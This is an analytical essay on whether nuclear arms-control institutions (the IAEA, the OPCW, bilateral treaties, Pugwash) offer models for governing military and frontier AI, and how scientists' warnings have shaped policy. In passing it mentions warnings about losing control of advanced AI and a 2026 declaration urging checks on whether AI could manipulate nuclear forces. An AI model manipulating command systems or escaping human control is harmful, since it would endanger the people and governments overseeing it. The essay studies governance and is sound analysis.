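Grossi's experience of running an inspectorate gives his objection weight, but it applies to a much larger task than the one his agency performs. IAEA inspectors account for a few materials rather than manage the world's nuclear industry, and an AI agency could likewise count chips without understanding every algorithm. His comparison with Rosatom also leaves out the safeguards agreements behind the IAEA's work. These agreements bind states, and a company's voluntary guarantee would be much weaker.

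Grossi also had his career to consider, because Argentina had nominated him to succeed Guterres, as Dialogue Earth reports, and any permanent member of the Security Council can block a candidate. A rival candidate, the Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, took the opposite position in September, telling AFP that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons because a third world war would involve both. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the interview, reports that she wanted Trump and Xi to agree on the technology's future. She offered no design for an agency. Taken literally, her comparison would let a few powerful countries keep their military AI while everyone else gave it up.

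Guterres warned on the same day that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). The following day, in Time's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued that governments had managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Guterres returned to AI regulation on 22 September in his last address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, Reuters, 2026).

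Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thought an IAEA-style agency for AI was unlikely. He said that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but that verifying one was practically impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he attributed this to the secrecy around advanced work, the huge number of users, and the ease of building AI into other systems. He also stressed the Pentagon's attitude. This was his own assessment, though it fits his government's resistance to new rules in Geneva. His argument is strong against a ban on all military AI but much weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need big buildings and scarce chips.

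China has shown more interest in an international body, but not in one with inspectors. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to stop a few countries and companies from monopolising AI. Its role would resemble the half of the IAEA's work that promotes nuclear technology. Developing countries insisted on that half in 1956, and few of them would be likely to join an AI agency that offered nothing similar.

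On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is close to Grossi's recommendation of common criteria and some guarantees from companies. It also shows the weakness of that approach, because each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate.

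Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

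### Does the IAEA comparison hold?

Critics challenged the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's statement. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argued that the two technologies are too different. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) accepted that safeguards provide confidence that countries are not diverting nuclear material, but doubted that safeguards were a good model for AI. Belfield replies to three such criticisms.

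Some critics argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists disagree about future models, and expects tests of each new generation to supply evidence. The IAEA's history supports his case, because the agency opened before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on safeguards. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historical essay from RWTH Aachen, makes the related point that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. But agreement that AI matters for national security may also make governments want more of it, since a test showing that a model is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks would interest generals as well as alarm regulators.

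Others object that software is intangible, so inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. This is a good reply for frontier models as long as better models keep requiring more computing, and Belfield admits that his plans would be much less compelling if they stopped. His reply does not help with a small targeting model that an army can train on a few chips.

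Belfield argues, against the harshest critics, who say the IAEA has already failed, that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. This is fair for declared material but too generous about secret plants, and he was writing before inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium in 2025. Even so, an AI agency with the IAEA's record would be much better than none. It could detect many violations but would depend on governments to respond.

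### The military gap

The IAEA's Statute prohibits using the agency's assistance for any military purpose. Belfield adapts this rule for AI but replaces the military test with the principle that nobody should develop or deploy frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". An army that guarded its models well and tested them carefully could meet that standard while using them to pick targets.

Restoring the original wording would not solve the problem. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but none has promised to do without military AI, and the Pentagon buys frontier models openly. An inspector who found a civilian model in military use would often be reporting something the government had already announced.

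Copying the whole nuclear bargain would mean recognising a few military AI powers and having every other country promise to forgo military AI. Ukraine, Turkey, Israel and South Korea already make military systems that use AI, and they would have little reason to give them up while the United States, China and Russia kept theirs. India complained about a similar division in 1956, when most of the affected countries had no nuclear industry to lose.

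The authority OpenAI proposes would cover "any effort" above the threshold, which, taken literally, includes military laboratories. But the statement never mentions armed forces or explains why a nuclear power would admit inspectors to such a laboratory. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, as the title *International Governance of Civilian AI* indicates. O'Keefe relies on governments to regulate frontier development at home, but a government can supervise its companies without opening its military to outside inspection.

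Belfield's plan might reach armed forces indirectly. Armed forces buy most of their frontier models from companies, so an agency that inspected those companies could check how a model had been trained and secured before any army received it. That is more than IAEA inspectors can do for bombs. But the agency would not see what an army later did to the model on a classified network. A government that found the rules a nuisance could also train its own models.

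Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies combine their frontier training in one public-private project. The project resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but that plan would have included the Soviet Union, whereas Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase. He argues that a joint project would be less adversarial than separate national ones. Allied governments might agree, but Chinese officials could easily see it as the West pooling its resources to stay ahead.

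A more limited version of the IAEA could still help limit the spread of military AI. An agency that lent computing power to poorer countries could forbid them to use it for military work, as the IAEA does with its own assistance. It could enforce this rule more easily than a uranium supplier can, because it could cut off a borrower's access to a data centre immediately. But it could not recall a model that the borrower had already downloaded, and the rule would not affect countries rich enough to buy their own chips.

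### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The convention bans chemical weapons for all members, with no recognised powers allowed to keep an arsenal. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. They destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States finished the last of them in July 2023. Inspectors also visit chemical factories to check that civilian work is not hiding a weapons programme. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

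Some members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, and a year later Britain accused it of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. The OPCW is much better at verifying the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones, and the IAEA has had the same difficulty.

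The OPCW shows that great powers will sometimes let inspectors watch them dismantle an arsenal. But by the 1990s chemical weapons were not very useful to those powers. Masks and protective suits let trained troops survive an attack, ageing shells leaked, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons for deterrence. AI that helps a commander find targets faster, by contrast, is becoming more useful every year. A government could also secretly keep a copy of any model it claimed to have destroyed.

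This precedent therefore fits a ban on one kind of weapon better than a limit on military AI in general. If governments outlawed autonomous weapons designed to attack people, as the ICRC proposes, inspectors could watch them destroy purpose-built machines and investigate suspected attacks. Inspectors would still struggle with ordinary drones that an army could convert by changing their software.

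The attitude of companies would matter too. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to work out how inspectors could visit factories without taking trade secrets. Belfield points out that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, and it still has no inspectorate. AI companies have as much to hide as the drug companies did, so their cooperation is far from certain.

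### An agreement among a few states

A few leading states could also limit military AI without creating an agency, by checking each other's compliance as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They would not need an international staff that they all trusted, and two governments can match concessions more easily than 190 can.

A small agreement can prepare the way for a larger one. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Their agreement never fully took effect, but the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years later.

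An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading companies in frontier AI. Belfield's club of American allies would be easier to form but would leave out the rival whose military AI worries its members most. Smaller countries would have no say in a US-China agreement and might refuse to follow rules that the two powers had written for themselves.

The number of producing countries is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine are testing these weapons in combat, and Turkey, Israel, Iran and others export armed drones. An agreement that left them out would cover only part of the supply, and each new producer would give the original parties another reason to abandon it.

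## Have scientists' warnings changed policy on either technology?

Scientists have changed nuclear policy a few times, mostly when politicians were undecided or already wanted an agreement. They helped put American atomic energy under civilian control in 1946 and end most nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. They did not achieve international control or stop the hydrogen bomb. AI researchers have campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, but governments have not agreed to any binding limit. Google accepted a limit in 2018, after its staff protested, and dropped it in 2025.

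### The campaign for civilian control

Until Hiroshima, secrecy rules stopped the bomb project's scientists from arguing in public. In the autumn of 1945 they formed groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites, and these soon merged into what became the Federation of American Scientists. That December, scientists in Chicago began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The scientists first opposed the May-Johnson bill, which Truman asked Congress to pass on 3 October. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a War Department official and a lawyer had worked on the bill with Stimson's Interim Committee. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers, allowed military officers to serve on it, and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. According to the American Physical Society, the scientists argued that civilians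 should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control.

The best-known scientists did not join them. Bush and Conant testified for the bill, and *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Most of the opposition came from less famous colleagues, about thirty of whom went to Washington that autumn to lobby and give interviews. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House committee, which had received many protests, had begun overhauling the bill.

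The delay gave Senator Brien McMahon time to introduce a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The act put five civilians in charge of a new US Atomic Energy Commission. Some of Truman's own officials had also disliked the May-Johnson bill, so the scientists faced a divided government.

They got less than they had hoped. The Act allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets in order to harm the United States, a harsher punishment than the one they had protested against. The civilian commission also went on making bombs. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield* that Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained in 1948 that the commission was too afraid of offending conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.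 Truman ordered work on the bomb three months later, and in 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, partly because of his opposition.

### What the domestic fight cost

The historian Barton Bernstein thought this campaign left the scientists little time for the American proposal to the United Nations. The dates support his view, since Congress debated the two bills from October 1945 to July 1946, the same months in which American officials designed their plan, appointed Baruch and presented his version. Zaidi and Dafoe write that both Baruch's appointment and the spy scare of February 1946 caught the scientists unprepared.

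More time might not have helped much, because Truman and a few people around him chose Baruch, and the scientists had no access to them. Stalin would still have been an obstacle to any plan. Bernstein's point therefore helps explain why the scientists had so little influence over Baruch's changes, but not why the talks failed.

The scientists influenced the earlier stages. Oppenheimer put many of their ideas into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and domestic pressure made Truman commit to international control before his secretary of state had asked Moscow for anything in return. They were less successful at changing what the public believed. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the "secret" of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Groves kept talking as if there were a single secret, despite scientists' repeated explanations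 that none existed.

Officials respected the scientists' knowledge more than their judgement. After Oppenheimer told President Truman he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". The diplomat George Kennan found the scientists he met in 1946 politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Yet scientists forecast the date of the first Soviet bomb much more accurately than Groves, whom officials trusted.

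### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, helped organise the meeting and the many that followed. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments.

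In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December, but the proposal did not settle the dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. Public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more to bring about the treaty than the detector proposal. Scientists had helped create that fear, notably the chemist Linus Pauling, who gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

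Some writers also credit an international network of scientists with preparing the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still saw nothing wrong with missile defences.

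*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives most of the credit to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In Adler's account, these experts developed the theory of arms control in the United States, where the government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. The theory then spread to the Soviet Union. The community consisted of several factions, and some members would have preferred disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure.

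Adler's account fits the order of events, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They feared American technology, and by 1972 they had enough missiles to accept limits without falling far behind. Support for missile defence was also weak in the United States, where the Senate came within one vote of blocking a new system in 1969. The experts explained why a country might be safer without defences, but governments might have reached a similar bargain anyway to save money. If Adler is right, meetings between AI researchers from rival countries will achieve little unless at least one government adopts their ideas.

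### Maas's three lessons

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied this history to military AI in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He argues that norms can slow the spread of weapons once institutions support them, that organised experts can bring about arms control, and that many military AI systems will have accidents even if people formally control them.

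The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the strongest evidence for his claim about norms. McNamara likewise argues that the treaty stigmatised nuclear weapons and that governments could stigmatise dangerous AI practices. But most of its members may never have wanted a bomb, whereas many armies want AI. A norm against machines that choose which people to kill is more plausible than one against all military AI.

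Adler's history supports the claim about experts, though the experts he describes had the attention of a superpower. McNamara adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments were.

Maas's argument about accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal", meaning bound to happen eventually, in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot fully see and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, finds both properties in many AI systems. Machine-learning software is opaque, and on a battlefield it has to react quickly to incomplete data and deliberate deception.

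Adding safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one is another part that can fail. People may also trust the machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews nominally controlled the batteries, but Maas cites the case as an example of operators habitually approving an automated system's recommendations. A rule requiring a human decision would not necessarily have prevented the deaths.

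A weakness of Perrow's theory is that it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen. The nuclear powers have had many false alarms but no accidental nuclear war, and people disagree about whether good procedures or luck prevented one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The system had failed much as Perrow would have expected, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz note that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

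Petrov had a few minutes to decide and a reason to doubt the warning, because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. Maas accepts that human checks can work when decisions are slow. His argument is therefore strongest against relying on human approval in fast systems, and it supports giving people more time to decide as well as a formal veto.

The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it is to separate AI accidents from ordinary ones. A Tomahawk missile destroyed the school on 28 February 2026, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. The Alva Myrdal Centre cites a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was Maven's processing of old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Outdated information also led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, though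 no such software was involved. But a system that helps an army strike hundreds of targets a day leaves people less time to notice outdated records.

### Warnings about military AI

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, published an open letter that thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which they described as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms" (quoted in Rosert and Sauer, 2020, *How not to stop the killer robots*). They also warned that, unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would need no rare materials and would become cheap and common.

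In 2016 the governments meeting in Geneva decided to set up a formal group of experts. The letter may have encouraged them, but they have still not agreed on a ban. In 2018 many researchers pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge bound only those who signed it, and armies could hire others.

Google's employees had more leverage because they worked for the supplier. In 2018 they learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, which at the time used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June the company decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, though it said it would continue other military work.

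The protest changed Google's policy for nearly seven years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. In February 2025 Google removed the restrictions, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By May 2026 Google had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, while Anthropic had been excluded for keeping its own limits.

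The latest appeal links AI to nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago, where Franck's committee had worked. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists AI in nuclear command among the subjects they discussed. A year later, more than 200 people attended a second assembly near Rome. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also urges nuclear states to check whether AI could manipulate their forces and to give leaders more time to decide.

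No government has yet adopted the proposed treaty. "Reckless" is also a weak word to use in a treaty, because a government could sign and then call its own use of AI careful. The checks are more practical because a country can do them alone. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who calls the declaration "a useful starting point" and wants governments to turn its principles into rules.

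### Warnings about AI in general

Many of the best-publicised warnings of 2026 were about losing control of advanced AI, whoever uses it. The Rome declaration also covers this risk and calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Clarke reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of such work.

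In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left that company by early October and called its culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they disputed, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

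These events drew public attention to AI risks, and OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls. But Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI by early December. The departures were also not over autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

Rotblat's career is relevant to Bengio's advice. His departure did not slow the Manhattan Project, but he later used his freedom to build Pugwash. Colleagues who stayed, such as Oppenheimer, had much more influence on policy, at least until they opposed something the president wanted. Leaving an AI company may likewise make it easier for researchers to speak out, but the company then loses people who could have objected from inside.

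### Researchers as arms-control experts

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers should go beyond warnings and take a leading role in developing the technical side of arms control, because diplomats and nuclear inspectors have no reliable way to check whether a model will behave dangerously. A related paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), calls for researchers to be involved at every stage of regulation and proposes defining AI weapons by how they behave.

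Fujimoto and Benz propose research on three problems. Rivals need to agree which weights, code, training data and logs they could share with inspectors, and how to protect the rest. Researchers could use simulated negotiations to study how adversaries might cooperate, and could look for signs that officers are gradually losing real authority to software. On this last problem, Fujimoto and Benz make the unusual argument that each country might want its enemies to keep people in control, because it has more to fear from their machines.

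They also suggest limiting computing power for military AI only, which would spare civilian developers. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in general-purpose ones, and want researchers to test this. But such a limit would not cover small targeting models, and inspectors would have to enter military data centres to check compliance.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that inspections can expose a country's weaknesses and that governments never agreed on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention, but they argue that such obstacles make the risks more urgent. That urgency is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that governments would use the results. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits and favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. Both work at a US national laboratory, so they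 are closer to government than most of the researchers they address.

### How the two groups differ

The atomic scientists had worked for one government, and many returned to universities after the war. Leading AI researchers mostly work for companies that compete for staff and customers, and they have more money at stake than the atomic scientists did. They can pressure an employer, as Google's staff did, but they have no similar influence over an army that can buy from other companies.

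Secrecy restricted the atomic scientists more than it restricts AI researchers. During the war it kept Szilard, Bush and Conant from effectively challenging Groves's claims about Soviet uranium, and afterwards scientists who spoke out risked investigation. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. AI researchers can discuss most basic science freely, but company rules limit what they can say about the newest models, and military tests are often classified.

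The atomic scientists disagreed about the May-Johnson bill and the hydrogen bomb, but they largely agreed that other countries could soon build atomic bombs. The Soviet test of 1949 proved them right. AI researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and no single test is likely to settle the question. These researchers have been more united on autonomous weapons, where the danger is easier to describe.

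The atomic scientists also had better, though uneven, access to decision-makers. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer sat on official committees while their younger colleagues lobbied from outside, and from 1957 a committee of scientists advised the president directly. The heads of AI companies can now reach presidents easily, but their researchers mostly rely on open letters. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts say researchers at frontier companies and experts on nuclear deterrence "rarely speak". The Rome assembly brought people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together with nuclear experts for three days. Soviet scientists took part in Pugwash from its first meeting, but Clarke's list of the AI companies represented near Rome includes none from China.
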